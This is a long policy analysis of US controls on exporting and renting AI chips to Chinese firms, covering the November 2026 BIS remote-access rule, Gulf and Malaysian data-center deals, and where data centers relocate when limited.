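A B200 has about 2.3 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, so the full cluster would equal roughly 82,000 H100s. That is about 8% of the computing power ChinaTalk estimates China gets through remote access, so a dozen customers of this size would account for nearly all of it.

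The plan also shows that renting can come close to owning. Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and the project would have increased that about 25 times. An operator that small would probably need a long contract from ByteDance before anyone lent it the money. If ByteDance's payments covered most of the cost of the GPUs over their useful life, ByteDance would bear much of an owner's financial risk, while Aolani would remain the importer named on the paperwork.

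### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a Chinese startup that makes an AI agent, moved to Singapore in 2025. Before Meta acquired it, Manus wanted to distance itself from its Chinese roots and attract American investment, according to Interactive Brokers' summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Chips do not seem to have been the main reason for the move. Manus built its product largely on other companies' models, so it needed investors and access to those models more than it needed a large training cluster.

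In January 2026, soon after Meta announced its purchase of the company, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. A company that leaves China to escape American restrictions can therefore still face Chinese ones, especially if its founders, engineers or early research are still in China.

Moving the headquarters is a poor way to recover compute on a large scale. A startup with a hundred employees can move in a few months, but ByteDance has tens of thousands of employees and a large business in China, and Beijing would be unlikely to let it leave. Even if many small firms moved, China would gain from their compute only to the extent that people or companies in China still benefited from it.

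### The guidance of May 2026

The rules for subsidiaries became confusing in 2025 because of how BIS had written the AI Diffusion Rule. For the most advanced chips, the rule moved the November 2023 headquarters test into a new section, as part of a worldwide licensing scheme. BIS then announced that it would not enforce the scheme, so sellers had reason to ask whether the headquarters test still applied.

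The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said on 31 May 2026 that the license requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia therefore could not sell restricted GPUs to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a license. But BIS let legitimate data-center operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". The guidance did not restrict rental, so a Chinese company whose subsidiary could not buy GPUs could still rent them from a local data center.

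### The rule of November 2026

BIS restricted the rental of computation in an interim final rule released on 16 November 2026. (The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.) It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau, China or another D:5 country.

#### Who needs a license

Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer an advanced AI chip if it has "knowledge" that a data center in any foreign country will use the chip to provide a significant volume of computing power to a covered customer. The rule therefore restricts remote access indirectly, through licenses for the chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an analysis by the research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export.

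The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data center in Johor starts renting to a covered customer on a large scale, its owner or operator needs a license, even one that had no part in the original export. Without this provision, an operator could have imported GPUs for local customers and rented them to ByteDance the following month.

BIS reviews these applications case by case. A Malaysian company that wants to rent GPUs to a Chinese firm therefore faces a more lenient standard than the Chinese firm's own Malaysian subsidiary would if it tried to buy them.

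#### The threshold

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for individual chips. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The reported ByteDance cluster would be more than a hundred times the threshold. The 300 servers that the engineers from Beijing used would have been about three times the threshold if each held eight H100 or H200 GPUs.

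A customer can still do a lot below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 hours. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed, so 760 of them would need about five months for that run. Leading models in 2026 need far more computation, and developers also need computation for experiments before the final run.

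Operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips for Chinese customers separate from the rest. A customer that rents from several unrelated operators is harder to detect, because each operator may see only its own small contract.

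#### Exemptions and customer checks

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. It also makes the requirement harder to enforce, because the same GPU can rank videos or train a language model, and the bill would look the same either way.

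Data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries must check who their customers are and whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. A Singaporean startup with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese even if all its staff work in Singapore. These checks rely on the same ownership records that people who divert chips have learned to get around.

#### Five named countries

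A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal there. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. Amazon can therefore import GPUs for its own data centers in Malaysia without a license, but Aolani cannot. The exemption does not cover the restriction on Chinese customers, so Amazon would need a license for large rentals to ByteDance as well.

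The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. BIS also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives host governments a reason to police their data centers. Moving to Singapore is now less useful to a company like Manus as a way to get chips, because any company there without an American parent now needs a license to import them.

#### Dates

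- 19 November 2026: the rule takes effect.
- 21 December 2026: the grace period ends for shipments that were already on their way, according to AIAIAI.FYI.
- 19 January 2027: public comments close.
- 17 February 2027: data centers that were already providing significant compute to covered customers must have a license to continue.

Under the rule, an operator that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of GPUs, but much less so for one that could keep using its existing chips for three years. BIS also makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable", so an operator can't be sure its old contracts are safe.

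Press accounts differ on several of these points. For example, Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restricted data centers as being in the embargoed countries, and the 90 days as time for companies with pending chip sales to get licenses. Under the rule's text, the restriction depends on whether the customer is headquartered in an embargoed country, and the 90 days are for data centers that were already serving such customers.

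It is hard to predict how strictly BIS will review applications, partly because BIS did not write the rule, so its record on other licenses may be a poor guide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

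### First effects in Southeast Asia

Southeast Asian data centers had attracted American technology and Chinese demand. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, partly attributes the region's appeal to its willingness to do business with both sides. The November rule makes that much harder for operators that buy American GPUs and rent them to Chinese companies.

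SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is about five times the hardware cost of the ByteDance plan. The figure combines delays with cancellations, though, and a three-month wait for a license has a very different effect from a cancellation.

Samuel Tan, a property consultant quoted in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), says capital in Malaysia "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". He thinks developers may struggle to raise money if they rely on Chinese clients or can't show how they would follow the US rules. Data centers with a broader range of customers, including social media and e-commerce companies, seem less exposed.

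An unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian data-center project was more pessimistic, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators may have signed large electricity contracts ahead of demand, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. His estimate seems to assume that nearly all of the Chinese half could disappear. It is one person's opinion, and he gave no list of projects.

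Operators might never have built some of that capacity anyway. According to the same source, they sign for more electricity than they need in order to lock in the price, and accept that they may pay a penalty for not using it. Malaysia's trade minister puts the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts. That is roughly the peak electricity demand of all of Peninsular Malaysia, so it can't measure current computing there. The ByteDance cluster would need about 65 megawatts before cooling.

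Megaspeed was blacklisted a week after the rule, which makes the rule's effects harder to isolate. A bank that turned down a Malaysian data center in December may have been worried about the new license requirement, its customer being added to the Entity List next, or measures that American lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defense bill.

### Where the demand could go

Moving the rental to another foreign country does not help a Chinese company much, because the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered. A data center in Kazakhstan or Mexico needs a license to serve ByteDance on a large scale, just as one in Malaysia does. Another country is useful only if its operators check customers less carefully or worry less about losing American supplies. Early signs of such a move would be big GPU orders from young companies in places with few local AI customers, and new contracts with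 renters whose owners are hard to trace.

The United States may be an exception, because the license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and so appears not to cover GPUs that never leave America. Lawler's bill is meant to let the government control remote access itself. A large shift to American data centers seems unlikely, because American cloud companies know that Congress is watching and a Chinese AI developer would have to put its data and models on machines that US authorities can search. Such a shift would be visible in the cloud companies' records.

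SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to train more models at home and run them for users abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Training a large model needs thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data, so it is hard to divide among unrelated operators. Running a model is easier to split because each user's request can go to a different data center. Foreign users also get faster answers from a nearby server. A company could place several hundred GPUs with each of many operators and keep its scarce domestic clusters for training.

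To train models in China, companies need chips there, from Huawei or from smugglers. ChinaTalk attributes about a million H100-equivalents to remote access. If smuggled chips replaced half of that, smugglers would have to bring in about 500,000 more, or over 60,000 servers with eight H100s each, on top of the 452,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China already has. They could not do this quickly at the rates estimated for 2024. But SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of past smuggling, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. That would be about a million chips, at 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 with its share of the server and cooling.

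Prices would probably reveal a shift before any count of chips did. If renters turned to smuggled servers, the markup in China should rise above the 50% reported in 2025, while rents for GPUs in Johor should fall or at least rise more slowly than elsewhere. If neither price changed, BIS might be granting licenses, customers might be hiding their ownership, or other buyers might be taking the capacity so quickly that rents never dropped. Data on license approvals and data-center occupancy would help distinguish these explanations.

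The timing of Chinese model releases is weaker evidence. A model released in March 2027 may have finished training in Malaysia before the rule, and a delay could come from software problems or a lack of money. A steady fall over a year or more in the compute used to train new Chinese models would be stronger evidence, but most developers do not publish those figures.

### Should rental have stayed open?

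Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the Malaysian route was legal because the US government chose to allow it, and that the government had good reasons. A government might prefer Chinese companies to rent GPUs abroad because it can see more of what happens there and stop the rental later, and because American firms earn money from it.

Rented chips are much easier to track than smuggled ones. Nvidia knew about the plan for 36,000 GPUs in Malaysia, and inspectors could in principle visit the building and count them, whereas nobody outside China knows where most of the smuggled servers are. But neither inspectors nor the operator could easily tell whether ByteDance was training a video recommender, a coding model or something for the Chinese military.

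Lost revenue is a weaker argument for allowing rentals in late 2026 than it would normally be, because Nvidia has more orders than it can fill and a GPU that Aolani cannot buy will go to another customer. The rent goes mainly to the foreign operator. But in the longer run, Chinese developers who rent Nvidia GPUs keep writing software for CUDA and have less reason to help Huawei improve its own tools. If closing the rental route pushes them to Huawei's Ascend chips, Nvidia will find it hard to win some of them back when supply recovers.

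The power to cut off access gives a government more leverage over some customers than others. A company that runs its chatbot on rented GPUs needs them every day, and losing them would hurt it immediately. A company that has finished training a model can download the weights, so ending its contract would slow down its next model but leave it with the one it has. The threat also works only while customers are still renting, so a government that wants this leverage has to tolerate a good deal of rental first.

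John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, saw rental as a loophole. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called America's best AI chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". If the purpose of the controls is to limit the models that Chinese companies can train, he has a good case, because a rented GPU trains a model as well as one in Shenzhen. His case is weaker if most renters would otherwise use smuggled chips, which train models equally well and are much harder to find.

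Case-by-case licensing could keep some of the advantages of rental. BIS could approve contracts for running models and refuse those for training, or require operators to report what each customer uses, though it would still depend on operators to report the workload truthfully. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the remaining Chinese customers will mostly be those who stay below the threshold or hide who owns them, and BIS will know less about them than it knew about ByteDance.

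## Why some countries court chips and data centers

Chinese companies could rent GPUs in Malaysia because Malaysia wanted the data centers. Other governments want them too, and some plan much larger ones. In May 2025, American and Emirati leaders unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The cluster that ByteDance reportedly planned in Malaysia would use slightly more than 1% of that power.

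### What a host gives, wants and risks

Electricity is often the main attraction, because a new data center can wait years for a grid connection. In 2023, Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, opened a fast track that connects data centers in about a year instead of three or four. Gulf governments also offer desert land and public money. In November 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to provide $667 million to Humain, the kingdom's state-controlled AI company, for GPUs, substations and grid connections, according to *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (Arab News, 2026). India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centers. Malaysia could also offer neutrality, at least until the November rule.

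Host countries earn money from power and land, and some want part of the computing for their own ministries and companies. Gulf rulers also want closer ties with Washington and an industry that will outlast oil. Jobs are a weak reason to subsidize a data center, since it employs few people once it is running.

The host country has to build power stations and data centers for demand that may not come. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) currently does (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). If the United States then stopped approving chip exports, the UAE would be left with excess power capacity and empty buildings.

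War is another risk. In March 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Services at the two centers were still disrupted in September, as Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a target. Their map showed it beside an air base that American aircraft use. Reuters, cited by Stan, reported that the UAE was redesigning the campus as a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground, with air defenses around them. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan or what it would cost. The UAE gets its chips because of its close ties to Washington, which also give Iran a reason to attack the data centers.

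### Profit or politics

*Busted Sanctions* (2015), by the political scientist Bryan Early, examines why some countries help others get around sanctions. Some do it for profit. When American companies leave a market, firms from other countries can charge more there, and their governments allow the trade. Others do it for political reasons and give aid at their own expense, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba under the American embargo. Trade for profit is easier to stop because companies give it up when the penalties exceed what they earn from it, while a government already losing money for a political cause may continue for decades.

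Malaysia fits the profit-seeking type. Its data centers rent to Chinese companies because those companies pay, and nobody has shown that its government subsidizes the rent to help China. India has a border dispute with China and wants computing for its own economy and for American cloud companies, so it has little political reason to help China. The Gulf governments have political motives, but these mostly favor the United States. None of these countries is acting as the Soviet Union did toward Cuba. China could play that role if it supplied Huawei chips below cost to a country that the United States had cut off.

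Early's leading example of trade for profit was the UAE, where traders in Dubai resold American goods to Iran. Those traders could buy from many wholesalers. A Malaysian cloud company should be easier to deter, because it needs Nvidia's next generation of chips as well as the current one and has no comparable supplier. The first reactions to the November rule fit this. A Thai vice minister said the next day that her country did not want to be a hub for shipping chips on to China and would examine data centers more closely, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. The inspections will be better evidence than these promises.

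Early also finds that close American allies often do much of the trade that undermines American sanctions, partly because they expect the alliance to protect them. The more the United States relies on the UAE against Iran, the harder it becomes to punish an Emirati company that breaks the chip rules.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to settle the terms for every host at once. It published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, and put each country in one of three tiers:

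- **Close allies.** The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost without limit.
- **Embargoed countries.** China, Russia, the other D:5 countries and Macau still faced a presumption of denial.
- **Everyone else.** Each of these countries had a default limit of 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Malaysia, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and India were all in this tier.

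Several provisions loosened the default limit. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without using any of the country's allowance, and a government could double the allowance by signing a security agreement with the United States. Purchases by companies that BIS had approved in advance did not count toward the allowance either. An approved American cloud company could place up to 7% of its AI compute in any one middle-tier country, as long as it kept at least half of its total in the United States. An approved company from the middle tier could install up to about 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2027. The rule therefore gave host countries a strong reason to work through American companies or accept American security standards.

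Nvidia and Microsoft objected that countries in the middle tier would turn to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed out that the tier included many friends of the United States, who would wonder whether they could count on American chips in later years. These countries probably would have looked for another supplier. But China would have needed spare chips to sell them, and in 2025 Huawei could not meet demand at home. That May, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement within about a day.

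Chinese AI can also spread without Chinese chips. Fortune (2025) reports that Saudi companies, including the oil company Aramco, have spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. A large supply of Nvidia GPUs does not prevent this, because DeepSeek's models also run on them.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. President Trump began a tour of the Gulf the same day. BIS said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. No country reached its limit, so the prediction that limits would push buyers toward China remains untested.

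### Conditions after the rule

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (BIS, Federal Register, 2026) explains that, without the tiers, the older country groups and the headquarters test determined who needed permission. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in one of those groups because of old concerns about missile technology, but Malaysia and India were not. A Malaysian cloud company could therefore import GPUs without permission until November 2026, while a Saudi one had to apply. As a result, Washington had more control over the Gulf states, which already wanted to exclude Chinese customers, than over Malaysia, which served them.

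#### Agreements and quotas

According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a preliminary agreement would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs a year. About 100,000 would go to G42, the country's leading AI company, and 400,000 to American companies operating there. If each GPU is worth 2.3 H100s, as a B200 is, a full year's quota would exceed the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China accesses remotely.

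The expected license conditions would ban Chinese technology and staff from the sites, require operators to keep usage logs and let American officials inspect. But five months after the announcement, Chavez found that the two governments were still negotiating and that Washington had not authorized the chips for the campus. Approvals came in November 2025, and Humain could buy up to 35,000 GB300s, a version of Blackwell, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. These are equivalent to at least 80,000 H100s, so one Saudi company was allowed more than the Diffusion Rule's default limit for the whole country.

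The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the US government has not published. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing them so that investors know what to build. Publishing them would also let outsiders judge whether the requirements could stop a Chinese company from renting the chips through a subsidiary.

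#### Contracts between companies

Microsoft used a contract to control its partner G42. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. Despite its name, their "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" is a contract between the two companies, which they negotiated with input from both governments. According to Chavez, it commits G42 to obey American export law and screen its customers to exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, rather than having to sue a royal-backed company in an Emirati court.

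G42 also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. The contract did not require this, but the prospect of American chips and investment was apparently enough to persuade G42. But the contract seems to cover only systems that Microsoft runs, and by October 2025 neither Stargate UAE nor the Saudi projects had a similar public agreement.

#### Approval in advance

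The validated end user program lets a data center obtain approval once instead of applying for each shipment. Chavez found no public report that any of the four main Gulf projects had joined it. In July 2026, BIS made a separate list for the UAE. The list lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, receive AI chips without a license. Other buyers in the UAE, including state-owned corporations not on the list, still need one.

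The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. Under the Federal Register notice, they must become American companies by then or apply again. A host country that wanted to build a national AI company may therefore have to let it become American to keep the approval.

Expiry dates give Washington some leverage, but until those dates it gives up much of its control over individual shipments. US officials had disagreed over licenses for G42 because the company might serve Chinese customers. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a former Commerce Department official who said there would no longer be room for such debate. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the change, citing reported concerns about diversion to China. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump crypto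 company.

In the rule, the United States credits the UAE with helping it in the war against Iran. Saudi Arabia and Israel did not get the same status. Chip access has become a reward for military help as well as for good export controls, and a government that earned access through military help will expect some tolerance later, much as one would predict from Early's research.

### What the hosts actually have

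Data-center announcements come long before working machines. A host country may announce a campus years before it has the electricity to run it, and a finished building may stand empty until the chips arrive.

| Host | Power | US permission for chips | Chips known to be there | Main foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Up to 23,500 MW for 117 data centers, much of it unused | Not needed before November 2026, except by Chinese-owned buyers | No public count | American and Chinese cloud companies |
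| UAE | Buildings for 200 MW finished, 5,000 MW planned | No license for the government and ten named companies | About 7,000 H100-equivalents at Microsoft in late 2025 | Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia |
| Saudi Arabia | 100 MW under construction at one site, 3,000 MW planned by 2030 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | At least one shipment of unknown size | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, xAI |
| India | Several gigawatt-scale campuses announced | Not needed, except by Chinese-owned buyers | Up to 38,000 GPUs in a public program in late 2025 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon |

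#### Malaysia

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). That total can't be converted into a number of AI chips, because it also pays for land, buildings and ordinary cloud servers.

In July 2025, in response to American pressure, Malaysia began requiring exporters of American AI chips to get a permit and give the authorities 30 days' notice. The rule applies only when chips leave the country, so it doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them in Johor.

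Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that he could not see what law would let him investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, if it had bought GPUs for its own data centers. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that he is considering a law that would require applicants to disclose where a data center is, who operates it and how many GPUs it will import. A government that knew the number of GPUs at each site could notice if some went missing. In Indonesia, Ang reports, officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found unused server racks without GPUs, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

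#### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus by early December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that they were only starting commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other equipment. The buildings are 4% of the planned campus. The campus's developer is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*).

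The clearest count of chips already in the country comes from Microsoft, which reported in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s there, or about 7,000 H100s, and licenses to add nearly three times as many.

Estimates that convert announced gigawatts into chips could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Chavez reports that the campus's first gigawatt would support around 100,000 GPUs, or 10 kilowatts each. A Saudi plan with Nvidia allows about 3 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate a gigawatt could run more than 300,000 GPUs, so the 100,000 may be only a first batch.

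#### Saudi Arabia

Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Bloomberg in August 2025 that data centers in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026, each with a capacity of up to 100 megawatts (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia’s Humain to launch data centers with US chips*). Semafor reported at about the same time that Humain had secured power for one 100-megawatt site.

A year later, much of the program was still at an early stage. Humain and a partner had begun building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, Humain was inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt data center in Riyadh, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports. Humain had also raised its 2030 goal from 1.9 gigawatts to 3 gigawatts.

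*HUMAIN Receives Latest NVIDIA AI Chips to Power National AI Ambitions*, from MENA Startup Digest, reports a delivery of chips to Humain but doesn't give the number. A Humain cluster of Nvidia chips runs work for the Ministry of Commerce, and Middle East AI News calls it a small fraction of what Humain has promised. In November 2025, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for up to 600,000 GPUs over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The approval for 35,000 GPUs would cover about 6% of that, though GPUs that stay in the United States need no export license.

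Humain's next step is more modest and better defined. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) describes about 6,000 GPUs from late 2026 and 21,000 newer ones in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer would get 50 of the 84 megawatts. According to Saudi Gazette, other plans include a site of more than 500 megawatts for Elon Musk's xAI and up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs that Amazon would run in Riyadh. AMD and Qualcomm also have agreements for hundreds of megawatts. Some of these plans may count the same sites or power, so adding them up would probably overstate the total.

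#### India

India relies less on a single state company. The government pays part of the rental price of GPUs for Indian startups and researchers. By late 2025, private providers had committed about 38,000 GPUs to the program, though some were not yet running.

American companies plan to invest heavily in India. Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025, and in December Microsoft announced plans to invest $17.5 billion in the country and Amazon $35 billion. These sums are spread over several years, and Amazon's covers much besides AI. Unlike Malaysia and the Gulf states, India has a large home market that its data centers could serve if foreign customers left.

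### Could a host become a compute haven?

Most host countries compete on electricity and money, but a country could also compete on regulation. A developer that faced strict safety rules at home could train its models in a country with few, which would be a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. Since the developer would bring investment, some governments would have a reason to keep their rules light. Stricter countries would lose part of the industry without making AI safer, and might then relax their own rules to win it back.

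Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that a compute haven, unlike a tax haven, would depend on other countries, because a government can't produce advanced GPUs alone. Belfield asks why the few countries that dominate the supply chain would send chips to a place that undercuts their own safety rules. Stockpiling would not help the haven for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield proposes to formalize the supplier countries' power in a treaty that would let countries import large numbers of advanced chips only if they met agreed safety standards.

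The Gulf agreements support the claim that suppliers are in control. In May 2025 the UAE had land, money and an American president's public backing, but it still had to wait for the chips. G42 gave up Chinese partners to improve its chances of getting them, and its current approval has an end date.

The agreements are evidence against the claim that suppliers would refuse to sell chips to a lightly regulated country. Belfield named the UAE and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers without an effective system for regulating frontier AI, and expected that they might resent limits on their supply. The United States approved the chips anyway. Its publicly known conditions concern Chinese access, security and reporting, and none requires a host country to regulate how developers test or release their models. The United States also wanted export revenue, Gulf investment, help against Iran and to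 keep Huawei out. A supplier that fears losing a market to a rival has a reason to sell even to a country whose safety rules it considers too weak.

Still, neither Gulf state is clearly a compute haven, because developers seem to go there for electricity and capital rather than to escape regulation. American companies would receive four fifths of the UAE's reported quota. Any American safety law that applied to developers wherever they trained their models would still cover OpenAI in Abu Dhabi.

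Belfield's reply also applies better to some countries than to others. If the United States adopted strict rules, it could block chip exports to a haven. A country that makes neither chips nor chipmaking machines would not have that option. The Netherlands could in theory withhold ASML's machines from chip factories, but that would be an extreme response to a dispute over where a company trains its models.

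Even the United States would have to choose to use its power over AI chip exports to prevent relocation. If it limited new AI chips at home but left unchanged its list of companies allowed to install them in the UAE, the eight American companies on that list could move installations planned for Virginia to Abu Dhabi.

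## Where data centers go when a large market limits them

An American company that can't install its GPUs in Virginia needs another place with enough electricity available, and such places are scarce. Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam have limited data centers, though none is nearly as large a market as the United States. Singapore's pause on new data centers clearly sent some projects to neighboring regions, but far less capacity moved than the announcements suggest.

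### How a company chooses a site

Developers usually start by asking when the utility can connect the site. In a crowded market the wait can be several years, and they will pay to shorten it. A 100-megawatt data center can run about 67,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, they would bring in almost $1.2 billion a year. If electricity fell from 8 cents to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the data center would save only $26 million a year. Not all of the rent is profit, but opening a year earlier is still worth much more than cheaper electricity.

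Tax can also matter more than the electricity price. At $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, the hardware would cost $2.7 billion. A 6% sales tax on it would come to $160 million, equal to six years of those electricity savings. Many American states exempt servers from sales tax to attract data centers.

The developer also needs permits, fiber-optic cables to its customers, and land for the buildings and substations. Some privacy laws and government contracts bar companies from moving data out of the country where they collected it. Access to chips now depends on a data center's owner as well as its location, since the November 2026 rule treats American and local companies in Malaysia differently.

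### Why training can move farther

A signal takes at least 110 milliseconds to travel from Virginia to Abu Dhabi and back. Whether this matters depends on the work, as these rough limits show:

| Work | Delay it can tolerate | How far away it can be |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping two copies of a bank's database identical | 1–2 milliseconds | About 100 kilometers |
| Talking with a voice assistant | A few tenths of a second | Usually the same continent |
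| Answering a typed question | About a second | Almost anywhere |
| Training a model | Hours, for commands and finished weights | Anywhere |

Distance slows AI agents more than chatbots if the agents have to query remote data repeatedly. An agent in Abu Dhabi that queries a database in Virginia 200 times, waiting for each answer, spends 22 seconds on network delay. Its owner could avoid the delay by copying the database to Abu Dhabi, if the law allows it.

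A large training run, by contrast, can happen far from users but needs most of its power in one place, so a remote region with a big power station may suit it better than a city with many small data centers.

An installation limit can also push computing abroad when the blocked data center was meant for work that isn't suited to moving. Suppose a company planned a new data center in Ohio for voice assistants. If it can't build there, it can move a training run from an existing American data center to Norway and use the freed GPUs for the assistants.

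### Singapore, Johor and Batam

Singapore paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022. It had about 1,000 megawatts of data-center capacity in 2021, according to Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* reports that Singapore added roughly 150 megawatts a year before the pause. Three more years at that pace would have added about 450 megawatts.

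The actual shortfall by 2022 was smaller because companies kept finishing buildings that already had approval. JLL's *APPD Market Report Article* lists three data centers that opened in 2021, a Google data center that opened in August 2022, and a Meta site due in 2023. Much of the pause's effect therefore came after the pause had ended.

Data-center capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, grew from 10 megawatts to 1,300 during the pause, according to Borneo Bulletin's *Byte-sized potential*. The 1,300 megawatts almost certainly include unbuilt data centers, which is the main reason that dividing the increase by Singapore's missing 450 megawatts gives an absurd leakage rate of nearly 290%. DC Byte (2024), a firm that tracks the industry, put Johor's total above 1,500 megawatts in February 2024, but that total counts both running sites and ones under construction,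 committed or at an early stage.

A better estimate would count only the running capacity in Johor that the pause caused. As a hypothetical example, suppose that at the end of 2022 Singapore had 300 megawatts less capacity than it would have had without the pause, and Johor had 200 megawatts running. Leakage would be 33% if the pause caused half of Johor's capacity and 67% if it caused all of it. The share caused by the pause is the hardest of these numbers to establish.

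The pause probably caused some of Johor's growth. The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024) describes a "rapid migration" to Johor and Batam, a nearby Indonesian island. But both places had cheaper electricity and labor, which would have attracted some companies anyway. Intelligent Data Centres, a trade magazine, expected the first wave of demand to come from Chinese cloud companies that were growing fast and needed space immediately. Some of them would presumably have chosen Singapore if not for the pause.

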